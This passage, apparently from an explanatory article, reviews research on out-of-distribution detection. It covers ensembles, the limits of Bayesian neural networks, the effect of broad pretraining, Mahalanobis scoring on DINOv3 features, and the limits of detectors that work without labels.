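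Larger models can have the same effect as more data. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) divided 24 ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, averaged the predictions within each group and measured the disagreement between groups. As the groups grew, their averages became more alike, and the disagreement on house numbers from SVHN collapsed, while the AUROC fell slowly. Kirsch suggests that a wide network resembles such a group because it averages over many internal units. In networks trained on handwritten digits, disagreement also shrank with width, but the AUROC for detecting pictures of clothing improved slightly, so measured uncertainty can evidently drop a lot without ruining the ranking of inputs.

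Real estimates don't always follow the theory either. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) reports that epistemic uncertainty from current methods does not fall steadily as the training data grow, and that it collapses as networks get larger. The experiments covered only simple, fully connected networks. The two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to separate. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports that some combinations of the two are impossible when aleatoric uncertainty is low. For example, if two networks are each completely certain, their disagreement can only be 0, when they agree, or 0.69, when they contradict each other.

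Better approximations of Bayesian inference would not necessarily help. In *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) studied infinitely wide networks, for which exact inference is possible. With common architectures, the uncertainty did not reflect where the training data lay, and finite networks behaved similarly. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021) traces this to the prior, the assumptions made before training about which functions are plausible. A prior that makes predictions uncertain away from the data would help, but such a prior is hard to specify for unknown kinds of input.

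Despite these problems, ensembles work fairly well in practice. Kirsch cites earlier studies in which they outperformed more complex Bayesian approximations on many tasks, including OOD detection. Their advantage may come from better predictions rather than from measuring disagreement. In *probly* (2026), a benchmark of uncertainty methods, deep ensembles clearly beat a single network at a different task, choosing which CIFAR-10 pictures to label next, but most of that lead came from better predictions. Even with randomly chosen pictures, the ensembles matched a single network that used its own uncertainty to choose. An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation as one.

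### What broad pretraining adds

The network that confused dogs with cats had been trained on only three classes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection, because it gives a network more features that might distinguish something new. Across 54 networks, higher accuracy on ImageNet-1K generally came with a higher AUROC for the MSP. Among networks with at least about 75% accuracy, the pretraining data made a larger difference on ImageNet-OOD. The AUROC jumped for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which contains the "unknown" classes.

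They also found that scaling up the model did not remove all errors. Even with the features of ViT-G/14 DINOv2, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was over 5%, and the best of six ordinary detectors did worse. But the oracle, a linear classifier, still ranked nearly 95% of pairs of in-distribution and OOD images correctly, so the features contained most of the information needed. Much of the remaining problem was finding the useful directions without OOD examples.

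More recent results suggest that simple detectors can find more of this information as networks improve. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) used DINOv3, a family of image networks that learn from pictures without labels. They left the networks unchanged, fitted a single normal distribution to the features of the ID pictures, and scored each picture by its Mahalanobis distance from the center, which requires no class labels. The table gives the AUROC, with the ID dataset first. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K.

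| DINOv3 network | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200, SSB-hard | ImageNet-200, NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 86.4% | 71.4% | 70.0% |
| Base | 92.3% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Large | 97.0% | 86.5% | 90.8% |

They compared this with ReSCOPED, a more complex detector that trains a small diffusion model on the same features. On the ImageNet-200 tests, the average gap between the two detectors shrank from 9.3 points with the small network to 0.5 with the large one, so the choice of detector mattered less as the features improved. The pattern was similar for text. On a set of user requests that included some unsupported ones, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose from 85.6% with the smallest of three Qwen3 language models to 90.3% with the largest.

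These results don't contradict Li and colleagues' main argument about networks trained only to separate the known classes. DINOv3 was trained on a far broader collection of images, so its features can represent the difference between a cat and a dog even if a developer's own data contain no dogs. That collection may also have included many of the test classes. Barkley and colleagues tested two detectors and caution that harder shifts may give different results. They report no FPR95 for the image tests. A detector with an AUROC of 90.8% may still accept many OOD images at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images.

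Whether an input is OOD depends on the classes a developer chose, which puts a further limit on a detector without labels. Suppose a set of pictures shows red and blue cars of two makes. One developer trains a classifier to recognize color, and a second developer trains one to recognize make. A green car of a known make is OOD for the color classifier but ID for the make classifier. A detector fitted to the unlabeled pictures gives the car the same score in both cases, so its decision will be wrong for one of the developers. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proves more generally that no single label-free algorithm can work for all unlabeled data. It suggests adding a few labels, but it is not yet known how many would be enough.
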